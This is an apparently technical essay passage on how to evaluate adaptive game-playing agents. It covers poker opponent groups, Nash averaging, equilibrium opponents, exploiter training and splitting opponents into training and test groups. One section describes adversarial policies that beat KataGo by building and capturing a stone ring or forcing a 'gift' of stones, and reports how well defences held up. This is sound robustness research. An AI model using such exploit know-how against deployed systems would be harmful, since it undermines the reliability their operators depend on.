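Chong and colleagues' bound is safe but very loose, because it assumes that scores are as spread out as possible. For 20 opponents and payoffs between −1 and 1, it guarantees with 95% confidence only that the error is less than 1, which is useless. Getting the error below 0.1 would take 2,000 opponents. In their follow-up, they use the fact that averages over many opponents are close to normally distributed. If σ² is the variance of the scores between opponents, keeping the error below ε with 95% confidence takes about (1.96 σ/ε)² opponents. For always-paper and an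 error of 0.1, that is 64 opponents instead of 2,000. For small groups they recommend the t-distribution, which allows for the extra uncertainty in estimating σ. With 20 opponents, it gives always-paper a margin of error of about ±0.19.

Two agents should face the same opponents, so that researchers can compare their scores opponent by opponent. An easy group raises both agents' scores, but subtracting one score from the other cancels much of that effect. Even so, a large difference can go undetected when the group is small. Chong and colleagues compared two prisoner's dilemma strategies, one of which beats 42% of all possible strategies and the other 31%. The difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in only four of ten samples of 50 opponents, but in all ten samples of 400.

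A paper's error bars may not account for the choice of opponents. Murgoci and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals based on eight training runs of AlphaExploitem. These show how much the result might change with a newly trained network, but not with 12 different held-out opponents. That second figure can't be calculated because the researchers wrote the opponents by hand instead of sampling them from a larger population, so the average strictly describes only those 12.

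### Putting two groups on one scale

An agent's average score can be higher against more exploitable opponents even if it plays less well against them, as could have happened with In-Context Exploiter's random opponents. In Leduc hold'em, AlphaExploitem won 1.10 chips a hand from its training opponents and 1.16 from the held-out ones, and Murgoci and colleagues conclude that it exploits unfamiliar opponents as well as familiar ones. But they also calculated each opponent's best-response ceiling, the most any strategy could win from it on average, and these ceilings support a different conclusion.

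The ceilings average about 1.53 chips a hand for the eight training opponents and 1.92 for the 12 held-out ones, so the held-out group was considerably easier to profit from. A fairer measure is the share of the available winnings that the agent collected:

share = (score − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

The table gives this share with two baselines, first zero and then the earnings of the equilibrium policy.

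| Leduc hold'em | Training opponents | Held-out opponents |
|---|---|---|
| **Average ceiling** | 1.53 | 1.92 |
| **Equilibrium policy** | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| **AlphaExploitem** | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| **AlphaExploitem's share, from zero** | 72% | 60% |
| **AlphaExploitem's share, from equilibrium** | 62% | 45% |

AlphaExploitem won 5% more against the held-out opponents than against the training opponents, but the held-out opponents were weaker and the average ceiling on winnings was 26% higher. Its share of the available winnings therefore fell by 12 percentage points. With equilibrium play as the baseline, the share fell by 17 points. This comparison is more informative because a player can earn the equilibrium amount without exploiting anyone on purpose. The equilibrium policy's winnings rose roughly in line with the ceiling, from 27% of it in the training group to 28% in the held-out group.

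This generalisation gap has more than one possible cause. If the held-out opponents reveal their styles more slowly, even an ideal learner would achieve a smaller share of the ceiling score against them. Training a second agent on the held-out opponents would show how much of that ceiling an agent can reach. F, the highest average score any fixed policy could get against the group, would be a better baseline than equilibrium play.

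The shares are meaningful only if scores and ceilings are in the same unit, and the paper's loose labelling doesn't make this clear. The ceilings can be checked using the opponent that folds 95% of the time. A player who keeps betting against it wins the 1-chip ante 95% of the time. Most of the remaining hands end when the opponent folds in the second round, after putting in 3 chips. That comes to 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 3 ≈ 1.09 chips a hand, which matches the published ceiling of 1.093, so the ceilings are in chips. The scores must be in chips too. If they were in big blinds worth 2 chips each, AlphaExploitem would have won 2.2 chips a hand from training opponents whose average ceiling is 1.53, which is impossible.

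The 72% and 60% are ratios of means. Each is total winnings divided by total available winnings, so opponents with the most to lose count the most. Murgoci and colleagues instead plot the mean of the ratios. They divide winnings by available winnings for each opponent and then average the results, so every opponent counts equally. For example, if an agent wins 1.6 of a possible 2 chips from one opponent and 0.1 of a possible 0.5 from a more cautious one, the ratio of means is 1.7/2.5 = 68%, but the mean of the ratios is (80% + 20%)/2 = 50%. The second figure is lower because it gives more weight to the agent's failure against the cautious opponent.

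The mean of the ratios becomes unreliable when a ceiling is close to zero. One of the seven held-out opponents in Kuhn poker plays almost at equilibrium and has a ceiling of 0.001 chips. An agent that lost 0.01 chips a hand to it would score −1,000%, which would lower the group's average by 143 percentage points. Murgoci and colleagues leave this opponent out, which is reasonable but removes an opponent against which trying to exploit can only lose chips. Subtracting the score from the ceiling gives a shortfall without any division. In Leduc hold'em, AlphaExploitem's average shortfall was about 0.43 chips a hand against training opponents and 0.76 against held-out ones.

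The same correction changes the Kuhn poker results, where AlphaExploitem won 0.38 chips a hand in training but 0.10 against held-out opponents. The average ceiling fell from 0.41 to 0.20, but the agent's share of it also fell, from about 94% to 49%.

Even the 49% is probably too high. One held-out opponent alternates between two of the training styles, the maniac and the folder, every 50 hands. Its published ceiling is 0.333, which appears to be the most that a single fixed reply could earn against the combination. The ceilings for the two styles separately are 0.25 and 1, so a player that adapted to each switch could average 0.625. With 0.625 as the ceiling, the agent's share falls to about 41%.

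In larger games, researchers usually have to approximate the best response by training an agent against each opponent. If that agent scores lower than the true best response would, the estimated ceiling is too low and the share is too high.

Many papers give no ceilings. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026) tests systems in which a language model develops strategies for an adversarial game. OpenEvolve, running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.452 against opponents seen during development and 0.262 against unseen ones. The paper says that OpenEvolve does not overfit and attributes its low scores to a failure to learn strong strategies. But this drop of about two-fifths could mean either that OpenEvolve did overfit or that the unseen opponents were stronger. Running the same fixed program against both groups would give some idea of how much harder the unseen group was.

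### Duplicates, cycles and rankings

A plain average also depends on how many opponents of each kind are in the group. Most of the 12 held-out Leduc opponents raise often, and only a few are cautious. One of the cautious ones is a looser version of the "nit", a player who enters few hands. Adding nine more copies of this opponent would lower the equilibrium policy's average from 0.53 to 0.39 chips a hand.

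Duplicates can also change which agent ranks first. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with three agents in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time, so none is better overall. If we add an exact copy of C, B beats two of its three rivals and A loses to two of its three, so the plain average puts B first and A last. Elo ratings, widely used in chess and Go, have the same flaw.

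When results form cycles, a ranking always depends partly on who else is in the group. *Coevolutionary intransitivity in games* (Richter, 2018) describes a tournament in which one of five players wins every game, one loses every game, and the other three beat one another in a cycle. Richter notes that we cannot tell from the results whether the winner's strategy was good or the others' were poor.

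Real evaluations produce similar conflicts. In *Beyond Static Evaluation*, the system ShinkaEvolve scored higher than OpenEvolve on a benchmark with fixed opponents when both ran on the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but OpenEvolve did better when the two played each other. The direct match doesn't settle which is better either, because cycles can make head-to-head results misleading. Chong and colleagues therefore recommend comparing strategies through a common set of opponents.

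Balduzzi and colleagues propose a method called Nash averaging, which duplicates cannot distort. It treats the evaluation itself as a game:

1. One imaginary player chooses an agent and another chooses a test opponent. The first receives the agent's score against that opponent, and the second loses the same amount.
2. Both players may randomise. A computer finds a Nash equilibrium of this game and, if there are several, takes the one that spreads its probabilities most evenly.
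3. Each agent's rating is its average score against the opponents, weighted by their equilibrium probabilities q*(σ):

N(π) = Σ_σ q*(σ) · u(π, σ)

When agents play one another, both imaginary players choose from the same list of agents. In the cycle example, A, B and C each get a weight of 1/3. If a copy of C is added, the two copies get 1/6 each, and A and B keep 1/3. Every agent's rating is 0 in both cases, which is correct because none is better than the rest.

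The method can change conclusions substantially. When Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to published results for 20 players, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari games, the human tied for first place with the best programs of the time. They suggest that programs had appeared better than people because the collection contained too many games that suited the programs.

But Nash averaging is poorly suited to measuring exploitation. The imaginary player picks opponents to minimise the agents' winnings, and so favours the opponents that are hardest to exploit. If the near-equilibrium player from the held-out Kuhn group is on the list, no agent's rating can exceed 0.001 chips a hand, however much it wins from the other six. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that their method is adversarial and that it prevents researchers from deciding which opponents matter.

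The ratings can also change abruptly. Balduzzi and colleagues describe three agents whose results mix a cycle with a conventional ranking. As the ranking component grows, all three ratings stay at exactly 0 until a threshold, where one agent's rating drops to −1.5. A tiny measurement error near the threshold could therefore change that agent's rating by about 1.5. Adding an agent can also shift the ratings, because the weights on the opponents depend on which agents are in the comparison.

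Nash averaging also cannot rank the best agents, because all agents with positive weight at equilibrium get the same rating, as *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes. The same paper points out that the method uses the size of each score, so one expected win of 10 counts for more than seven wins of 1. This may be appropriate in poker, where the aim is to win chips, but less so if the scores come from games with different stakes.

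Nash averaging is also limited to two-player zero-sum games, which rules out cooperative games such as Overcooked. Other games can have several unrelated equilibria, and the ratings depend on which one is chosen. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) explains that choosing the most evenly spread equilibrium brings back the problem with duplicates. If a player has one copy of strategy A and nine of strategy B, the most even spread gives A a probability of only 1/10.

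*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using a coarse correlated equilibrium. Here, a mediator draws a combination of strategies, one for each player, and no player can gain on average by ignoring the mediator and always playing one particular strategy. A strategy's rating is the average change in payoff from switching to it, which is never positive. The method selects the equilibrium where switching loses the most payoff. Adding copies of a strategy leaves every rating unchanged, regardless of the number of players or whether their interests conflict.

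Duplicates matter even more if developers use the scores to improve their agents. Liu and colleagues simulated a competition in which each new language model had to achieve the highest Elo rating on a fixed set of prompts. The models came to specialise in the skills the prompts tested most often. Similarly, choosing between versions of a poker agent by their average score against a group full of maniacs would probably produce an agent that specialises in beating maniacs.

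A simpler option, for researchers who know which opponents an agent will face, is to weight each test opponent by how often the agent is likely to meet similar players. *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (Morrill, Walsh and colleagues, 2023) presents RPOSST, an algorithm for doing this when testing against every opponent would take too long. RPOSST starts from the results of a few sample policies against a large pool of opponents or other test conditions, then selects a small set of tests and weights them so that the weighted average comes close to the score on the full pool. To guard against changes in which opponents matter, it optimises for the sample policies and target weightings on which the small test is least accurate. Morrill and colleagues tried it on data from computer poker competitions and on the racing game *Gran Turismo 7*, and found that a small set of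 tests was enough to identify good policies. Test designers still have to specify the range of weightings they consider plausible.

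## What an equilibrium opponent shows

An equilibrium opponent avoids the sampling and weighting problems of a held-out group because researchers need only one. Game theory also gives the highest average score any agent can get against it. But many policies reach that score, including some weak ones, so a good result shows little about how well an agent plays and nothing about whether it adapts.

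### Why no agent can beat it

Take a two-player zero-sum game with value V and an opponent that plays its part σ° of an equilibrium (π°, σ°).

1. No agent can average more than V. At equilibrium neither player gains by changing alone, so u(π, σ°) ≤ u(π°, σ°) = V for every policy π.
2. The limit is the same for every equilibrium. Suppose the game has a second one, (π′, σ′). Then u(π°, σ°) ≤ u(π°, σ′) ≤ u(π′, σ′), because σ° is the opponent's best reply to π°, and π′ is the agent's best reply to σ′. Swapping the two equilibria gives the reverse inequality, so all three quantities equal V.
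3. Adapting doesn't help. The opponent plays σ° in every hand, whatever happened before. An agent that has studied its past play still has to use some policy in the next hand, and that policy averages at most V.
4. A policy that uses only best-response actions averages exactly V. Against a fixed opponent, each action has an expected payoff, assuming the agent plays as well as possible afterwards. At the last decision of a hand, all actions with the highest expected payoff are equally good, and so is any mixture of them. The same then holds for the decision before, and so on back to the start of the hand. Every such policy therefore earns as much as π° does.

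An agent falls short of V only by choosing worse actions. Let Q(I, a) be the expected payoff of action a at information set I, as in step 4, and let Q*(I) be the highest of these payoffs. The shortfall is

V − u(π, σ°) = Σ_I P(I) · Σₐ π(a | I) · [Q*(I) − Q(I, a)],

where P(I) is the probability that play reaches I. A mistake therefore lowers the score only if play against this particular opponent reaches the situation and a better action exists there. In rock-paper-scissors no better action ever exists, so the test detects no mistakes at all.

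Testing against an equilibrium opponent can reveal when an agent mistakes a lucky run for a weakness in the opponent and switches to a worse action, but adapting well cannot raise the agent's score.

### Two flawed players with perfect scores

Two of the training opponents Murgoci and colleagues wrote for Kuhn poker show how much the test can miss. The "nit" bets and calls only with the king. The "maniac" also bluffs with every jack and calls every bet with the queen.

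| | Nit | Maniac |
|---|---|---|
| **Jack, with a chance to bet** | Never bets | Always bets |
| **Queen, facing a bet** | Always folds | Always calls |
| **Average result against equilibrium** | 0 | 0 |
| **Average loss to a best responder** | 0.25 chips a hand | 0.25 chips a hand |
| **A best response** | Bluff with every jack, fold the queen to a bet | Never bluff, call with the queen |

Both players earn exactly the value of the game in each seat, which averages to 0 over the two seats. They make opposite choices, but the equilibrium policy mixes its actions so that both choices earn the same on average. For example, a first player who passes with the jack always loses 1 chip. If that player bluffs instead, an opponent with the queen calls one time in three, so the bluff breaks even on average. An opponent with the king always calls, and the bluff loses 2 chips. The opponent is equally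 likely to hold either card, so bluffing also loses an average of 1 chip.

A best responder gains nothing by mixing. It wins 1/6 of a chip per hand from either player in the first seat and 1/3 in the second, an average of 0.25 across the two seats. An agent could alternate between the two styles throughout a session without losing anything to the equilibrium opponent.

The test detects more in Leduc hold'em, where more decisions have a clearly best action. The maniac written for that game loses 0.37 chips a hand to the equilibrium policy and 2.37 to a best responder. The nit still nearly passes, losing only 0.03 chips a hand to the equilibrium policy but 0.60 to a best responder.

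Murgoci and colleagues used an equilibrium opponent to check that learning to exploit others had not made AlphaExploitem a weaker player. In Leduc hold'em, its average result was close to 0, which is what the equilibrium policy earns against itself when the players share the two seats equally. This suggests that the agent avoids mistakes that lose chips against that opponent. The agent could still be easy to exploit, because the Kuhn maniac is exploitable and would get a perfect score on the same check.

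### The choice of equilibrium

The researcher's choice among the first player's many equilibrium policies in Kuhn poker determines which mistakes lower the score. The first player can choose any number α from 0 to 1/3, then

- bets the jack with probability α,
- bets the king with probability 3α, and
- after passing with the queen, calls a bet with probability 1/3 + α.

Suppose the agent under test sits in the second seat and either folds the king when facing a bet or bets the queen after a pass. The table shows how many chips per hand each mistake loses.

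| Equilibrium opponent | Folding the king to a bet | Betting the queen after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| **α = 0** | 0 | 1/6 |
| **α = 1/6** | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| **α = 1/3** | 1/6 | 0 |

With α = 0, the opponent never opens the betting, so the agent never gets the chance to fold its king. With α = 1/3, the opponent always bets the king, so if it passes when the agent holds the queen, it must hold the jack, which it folds to any bet. Betting the queen then wins the same 1 chip as checking. Testing with the middle value detects both mistakes, folding the king and betting the queen.

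Murgoci and colleagues state that they used α = 1/3, but their published results fit α = 0.1. In the first seat, the equilibrium policy should win 2α/3 chips a hand from the opponent that never bets or calls, and they report 0.067, which matches α = 0.1. The value of α also affects other players' results. Betting the queen after a pass costs about 0.12 chips a hand at α = 0.1 and nothing at α = 1/3, while the nit and the maniac average 0 at either value.

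### Claims to exploit an equilibrium opponent

Li and colleagues asked whether one model can "exploit any, even NE [Nash equilibrium], opponent". No model can exploit an exact equilibrium opponent in a two-player zero-sum game. In Kuhn poker, the nit would do as well against such an opponent as In-Context Exploiter did.

An agent can earn more than V against an approximate equilibrium, up to V + ε if the opponent's exploitability is ε. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their opponent was only an approximate equilibrium, and say this is why the best response's average was not exactly zero. To show exploitation, they would have to report ε and an average reliably above V.

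This is difficult when ε is small. For example, average winnings against the near-equilibrium player in AlphaExploitem's held-out Kuhn group can't exceed 0.001 chips a hand. Each hand is won or lost by at least 1 chip, so it would take nearly four million hands to distinguish winnings of that size from luck, far more than the 100 hands in each of AlphaExploitem's training sessions.

### Three players and games that are not zero-sum

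Part of the argument still holds with three or more players. An agent whose opponents all play their parts of the same equilibrium cannot average more than its own payoff in that equilibrium. So if In-Context Exploiter really earned more than the equilibrium policy in three-player Kuhn poker, its opponents were not at equilibrium. This is quite possible, because CFR is not guaranteed in general to reach an equilibrium with three players.

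With three players, equilibrium play may not protect a player from losses. Suppose each player chooses heads or tails, and a player who differs from the other two pays each of them 1 point. "All heads" and "all tails" are both equilibria, since anyone who changes alone loses 2 points. But a player who sticks to heads while the others play tails also loses 2 points every round, even though all three are playing their parts of an equilibrium, because they aren't all playing the same one. Step 2 of the proof shows that such a mismatch is harmless in a two-player zero-sum game.

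The same problem arises with two players if the game is not zero-sum. Suppose two partners each choose left or right and score 1 if they match. A partner that always goes left is playing an equilibrium strategy, and so is an agent that always goes right, yet together they score 0. The low score shows that they follow different conventions, not that the agent plays badly. Choosing at random is also an equilibrium strategy, and every agent averages 0.5 with a partner that does this. A score against an equilibrium partner therefore depends mainly on which equilibrium the researcher chose.

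### Training an opponent to beat the agent

A more direct test of safety is to train a new opponent, often called an exploiter, to beat the agent:

1. Freeze the agent's parameters, which leaves the exploiter with a one-player learning problem.
2. Train the exploiter with reinforcement learning until its results stop improving.
3. Measure the exploiter's average winnings in new games and subtract what it would earn at equilibrium.

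If the frozen agent still adapts during a session, the exploiter has to train on whole sessions and keep track of earlier hands. Otherwise, it may never learn to mislead the agent in one hand and profit from that in a later one.

The result is a lower bound on exploitability. If the exploiter learned policy β, then

E(π) ≥ V − u(π, β),

because exploitability depends on the worst possible opponent, and β may not be it. An exploiter that wins proves that the agent has a weakness. One that fails may have faced a sound agent, or it may have trained for too short a time or got stuck on a poor strategy.

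*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes ISMCTS-BR, which learns a best response to an agent by combining deep reinforcement learning with a computationally intensive search through possible continuations of the game. It also presents MADRID, which uses less computation and looks for game situations in which the agent plays badly, without training an exploiter.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used exploiters trained with PPO to compare several ways of training agents. Agents trained in two-player settings, including against a league of other agents, were mostly harder to exploit than one trained in a single-player setting. But the exploiters eventually won more than half their games against every agent, so none of the methods came close to an equilibrium.

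*VGC-Bench* (Angliss, Cui and colleagues, 2026) includes exploiters in a benchmark for competitive Pokémon battles. Each player brings a team of six creatures, sends four into battle and controls two at a time. There are roughly 10¹³⁹ possible teams. The researchers trained agents on 1, 4, 16 or 64 teams, then trained exploiters against the best agent for each number of teams. Some exploiters started from random parameters, and others from a network trained to imitate human players.

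Almost all the agents lost nearly every game to their exploiters. The only clear exception was the agent trained on a single team, which did noticeably better against an exploiter that started from random parameters. It did no better than the others against the exploiter that started from human play, so testing it with only the randomly initialised exploiter would have overestimated its safety. The 2025 version of *VGC-Bench* explains that a randomly initialised exploiter can struggle to win often enough against a strong agent to learn anything. Its exploiters that started from human play needed 3 million training steps to reach a win rate of about 100%.

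The single-team agent had also beaten Aaron Traylor, a former regional champion who has competed several times at the World Championships. So an agent can beat an expert and still lose almost every game to an opponent trained against it. The comparison with the other agents favours the single-team agent, though, because every exploiter test used the one team it had specialised in.

In cooperative games, exploiters need a goal other than minimising the agent's score. An opponent with only that goal can refuse to do its share of the work, and every agent then fails. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports this result in a coin-collecting game, where all agents scored 0. It instead requires the adversary to play in a way that would make sense with some partner. In another game, an agent scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with such an adversary,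 because the agent relied on both players moving around each other clockwise and the adversary went anticlockwise.

### The attacks on KataGo

The best-known exploiters play Go, a board game in which two players surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. It chooses moves with a neural network and a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits per move, and KataGo plays at a superhuman level with as few as 64.

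In 2022, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* presented an attacker that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. The attacker trained against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. During its search, it used the copy's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's parameters. It learned to make KataGo build a ring of connected stones, which KataGo wrongly treats as safe, and then to capture the ring.

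The attacker is otherwise a poor player that loses to amateurs. It also beat other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts have learned to carry out the attack.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's training games from positions in the attack. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, the original attacker's win rate fell considerably over the next six months. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether this defence and two others would also stop new attackers. The second defence alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer.

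| Program | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **KataGo, 2022, undefended** | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| **KataGo, December 2023** | New, ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| **KataGo, December 2023** | New, "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| **KataGo, May 2024** | New, ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| **After nine rounds of defence** | Attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
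| **After nine rounds of defence** | Separately trained | 512 | 81% |
| **Vision transformer** | Original with further training | 65,536 | 78% |

Every attack in the table except the gift attack is a version of the ring attack. The gift attack gets KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rules then forbid it from recapturing. Training this attacker took only 6% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

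The defences made attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, an article from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the new ring attack on the December 2023 version won only 27% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits. But Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a particular attacker was much easier than defending against the whole class of attacks. With at least 16 visits, the program from each round usually beat all the earlier attackers, yet the final attacker beat the programs from every round. Humans see only slight differences between these attacks and find them all about equally easy to stop.

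The separately trained attacker also shows why exploiters provide only a lower bound on exploitability. It won 81% of games against the final program at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, whereas the attacker from the ninth round won 42% at 65,536 visits. The first attacker's results alone would have made the program look almost safe with more search. Tseng and colleagues likewise attribute the apparent strength of three earlier programs to attackers that got stuck during training.

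A later paper, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), combines the two network designs in a system called ResTNet. ResTNet reduced an existing ring attacker's average success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. The paper leaves the design of other attacks to future work, so this figure shows resistance only to a known opponent. Tseng and colleagues' defended programs also resisted known opponents, but new ones then beat them.

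### Exploiting others without becoming exploitable

Shen and How (2022) explain in *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition* that to exploit an opponent in a two-player zero-sum game, an adapting agent must move away from equilibrium, which makes it more exploitable itself.

Play against the nit illustrates how much an agent risks by exploiting an opponent. One best response to the nit is to bet every jack and king when possible, call with the king and fold the queen to any bet. This wins 0.25 chips a hand from the nit but loses 5/12, or about 0.42, to an opponent that plays the best response to it. Suppose an agent uses this strategy in a random fraction p of hands and plays the equilibrium policy in the rest. It then wins p/4 chips a hand from the nit and risks losing 5p/12 to the worst possible opponent. With p = 0.2, it wins 0.05 chips a hand and risks losing about 0.08.

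An opponent can exploit the agent's adaptation in a way that a test with fixed opponents would not reveal. It could play like the nit for 30 hands, losing at most 7.5 chips, and then switch to the policy that wins 5/12 of a chip a hand against the agent's response to the nit. The opponent comes out ahead if the agent takes more than 18 hands to detect the switch.

An agent can adapt to some extent without becoming exploitable by moving between equilibrium policies. Against the Kuhn opponent that never bets or calls, changing α from 0 to 1/3 raises the first player's winnings from 0 to 2/9 of a chip a hand, while its exploitability in that seat stays at 0. But a best response wins 1 chip a hand, so the agent must leave equilibrium to get most of the available profit.

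Shen and How note that earlier methods limit the risk by re-solving parts of the game during play, using a model of the opponent. These methods need to know the whole game tree, so it is unclear how to apply them to games with continuous movement. Shen and How instead treat the opponent's policy σ as unknown and estimate it by Bayes' rule from the observed play D:

p(σ | D) ∝ p_NE(σ) · p(D | σ)

The first factor assumes equilibrium play until there is evidence of something else, and the second moves the estimate towards what the opponent has actually done. Since the equilibrium is usually too hard to calculate, they replace it with a group of policies that trained against a group of copies of the agent. The method then builds a single model of the opponent with three aims:

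- resembling the group of policies
- reproducing the opponent's observed actions
- playing well against the agent as the agent changes

The agent trains against this model, so the method updates parameters and does not work within a session as AlphaExploitem does.

The third aim matters more than it appears to from the Bayesian formula. An agent trained against even a perfect model of an equilibrium opponent could still learn an exploitable policy, because the nit and the maniac are both best responses to that opponent. A model that keeps learning to beat the agent can push it away from such policies. Shen and How found that the third aim made little difference against a fixed opponent but could be critical against one that kept learning.

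Shen and How's experiments measure adaptation and safety separately. Two players control different parts of a simulated robot, and one earns points for moving it forward and the other for moving it backward. Shen and How first train an exploiter against the agent, then freeze the exploiter and let the agent adapt to it from a limited record of play. Meanwhile, a copy of the exploiter keeps training against the agent as the agent adapts. The agent's score against the frozen exploiter measures adaptation, and its score against the learning one measures safety. Shen and How conclude that their method achieves both, but any exploiter's results give only a lower bound on how exploitable the agent is.

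## Which ways of dividing opponents are valid

Researchers have to divide opponents into a training group and a test group to measure how an agent does on average against opponents it hasn't met, and not just against an exploiter. Whether a division is valid depends on what the researchers want to claim.

If the training and test opponents are drawn at random from one source, the result supports a claim about other opponents from that source, as with In-Context Exploiter's random opponents. If the test opponents come from a different source, the result supports a claim about transfer to that source, but not to unfamiliar opponents in general. For example, the 2026 Overcooked benchmark by Jing and colleagues has only four families of hand-written test partners, so the sample size for a claim about transfer to new kinds of partner is four, and the researchers chose those four themselves. Adding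 partners from the same families would make the average more precise but would not support a broader claim.

### Splitting by opponent and by family

Researchers should set aside whole opponents for testing, rather than some of the games against every opponent. Suppose they record 1,000 hands against each of eight poker opponents and keep 200 hands from each for testing. All eight opponents are then in both the training and test sets, so an agent that has memorised a counter to each will pass. The stored-reply agent for rock-paper-scissors would pass new games against its two training opponents for the same reason. Lanctot and colleagues avoided this problem by training on 33 of their 43 rock-paper-scissors bots and testing on the other ten.

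Splitting by opponent is not enough if the collection contains several versions of one program. In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) used the Axelrod library, an open-source collection of more than 200 strategies. The library includes three versions of a strategy called Retaliate, with settings of 0.1, 0.08 and 0.05. In a tournament where 5% of moves were randomly flipped, each version won about 155 of its 175 matches on average. If a coin flip assigns each strategy to training or testing, there is a 75% chance that both sets will contain a version of Retaliate.

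Saved stages of one training run cause the same problem. In-Context Exploiter's CFR opponents for Kuhn poker from iterations 49, 50 and 51 call a bet when holding the king with probabilities 0.9898, 0.9900 and 0.9902. Holding out iteration 50 while training on the other two would barely test how an agent plays against new opponents.

To test a claim about new kinds of opponent, all versions of a program should therefore be on the same side of the split between training and test opponents. AlphaExploitem's test group in Leduc hold'em fails this requirement because at least four of the 12 held-out opponents are softened or loosened versions of training styles. Dividing the versions is right when the claim is about new settings of a known program.

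### A separate group for choosing settings

Training an agent involves many choices, such as how large each parameter update should be and which saved version to keep. If researchers base these choices on scores against the test opponents, those opponents no longer count as unseen, even if the agent never trains against them.

Murgoci and colleagues tuned AlphaExploitem for Kuhn poker against the same seven held-out opponents they later used to report its winnings. They tried four combinations of batch size, learning rate and session length, and kept the one that earned the most against those opponents, provided it finished training within the time limit.

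Choosing the best of several scores favours lucky ones. If all four combinations are equally good and each measured score has a normally distributed error with standard deviation s, the best of the four will be too high by 1.03s on average. The best of 20 would be too high by 1.87s. Retraining the winning combination with new random seeds removes the advantage of a lucky training run, but the chosen settings may still suit those seven opponents better than others.

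The remedy is a third group, usually called a validation group, which researchers use only to make choices. If the opponents come from a random generator, researchers can draw more, but hand-written opponents are scarcer. Murgoci and colleagues could have used three of their seven held-out Kuhn opponents for validation and the other four for testing, though the result would have been less precise.

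A rule that doesn't depend on test scores also works for choosing checkpoints. In their opponent-by-opponent results, Murgoci and colleagues averaged the last five recorded checkpoints of each run. Picking the checkpoint with the best held-out score would have introduced the same bias as picking settings that way.

### Training and scoring on the same population

Harper and colleagues trained strategies to win prisoner's dilemma tournaments. Their most successful strategy is a table with 64 entries, one for each combination of the opponent's first two moves, the opponent's last two moves and the strategy's own last two moves. Each entry is either "cooperate" or "defect". An evolutionary algorithm filled in the table by repeatedly changing and recombining candidate tables, scoring them against strategies in the library and keeping the best.

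Harper and colleagues ran a 176-strategy tournament 50,000 times. Trained strategies took the top 11 places. The lookup-table strategy averaged 2.955 points a turn, compared with 2.857 for DBS, the best human-designed strategy. Constant mutual cooperation would earn 3 points a turn.

Most of these opponents had also been in the training pool, so the result does not show generalisation. The 50,000 repetitions reduce the effect of luck but do not test play against strategies outside the library. Harper and colleagues mainly claim that their strategies outscore the other known ones, and the tournament supports this. They acknowledge that the best parameters depend on the pool of opponents.

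One of their findings may reflect this overlap. They found that tables that included the opening moves generally did better than tables that didn't, and concluded that first impressions matter in this game. But opening moves can also help identify which member of a fixed library one is playing. A table could then store a suitable reply for each recognisable opening, which would be much less useful against a different library.

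The tournament contains some held-out opponents, because most of the trained strategies were trained on an earlier version of the library that lacked DBS and several other strategies. Since Harper and colleagues archived their data, a researcher could calculate the trained strategies' lead over the human-designed ones separately for old and new opponents. If the lead were much smaller against the new opponents, part of the overall lead would probably come from familiarity with the old ones.

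### Memory between sessions

A test should state what the agent can carry over from one session to the next. If the agent keeps its memory, an opponent may be new to it only in their first session, because in every later session the agent already has information about how that opponent plays. With five sessions per opponent, four-fifths of the score comes from sessions against opponents the agent has already played.

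Under Harper and colleagues' tournament rules, players keep nothing from earlier matches, see no results from other matches and cannot identify an opponent by a name or label. They also don't know how long a match will last, so they can't plan to defect on the last turn, when the opponent can no longer retaliate.

Letting the agent keep its memory between sessions is legitimate if the claim is about an agent that learns throughout its deployment. The order of opponents then matters, so researchers should vary it and report the first session against each opponent separately. They should also state whether the opponents keep any memory.

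### What a language model may have read

A language model has usually trained on a large amount of public text and code before it plays any test games. The Axelrod library's code is public, and many of its strategies come from the scientific literature, so the model's training data may include both the code of a test opponent and advice on how to beat it. If so, keeping that opponent out of later training would not make it new to the model.

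*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that addresses a related problem. Contestants built agents for text-based social situations, such as haggling and organising collective action by workers. They developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers scored them on hidden ones. Contestants submitted only the code around the language model, so a team couldn't gain an advantage by paying for a stronger model.

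Hidden scenarios prevent contestants from fitting their code to the test, but the language model still brings what it learned in training. Smith and colleagues based the other characters on common patterns of human behaviour, including naive altruism, stubbornness and cooperation that depends on what others do. Any large language model has probably read about such behaviour. The contest can therefore show how well a team's code helps a model cooperate with these characters, but not whether the model could work out a strategy it had never read about.

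Researchers can reduce the uncertainty in several ways:

- Draw new opponents at random. The prisoner's dilemma opponents that Weis and colleagues generated in this way are very unlikely to appear in any text.
- Compare scores against famous and obscure strategies that have similar best-response ceilings and are equally hard to identify from their moves. A large advantage against the famous ones suggests recall.
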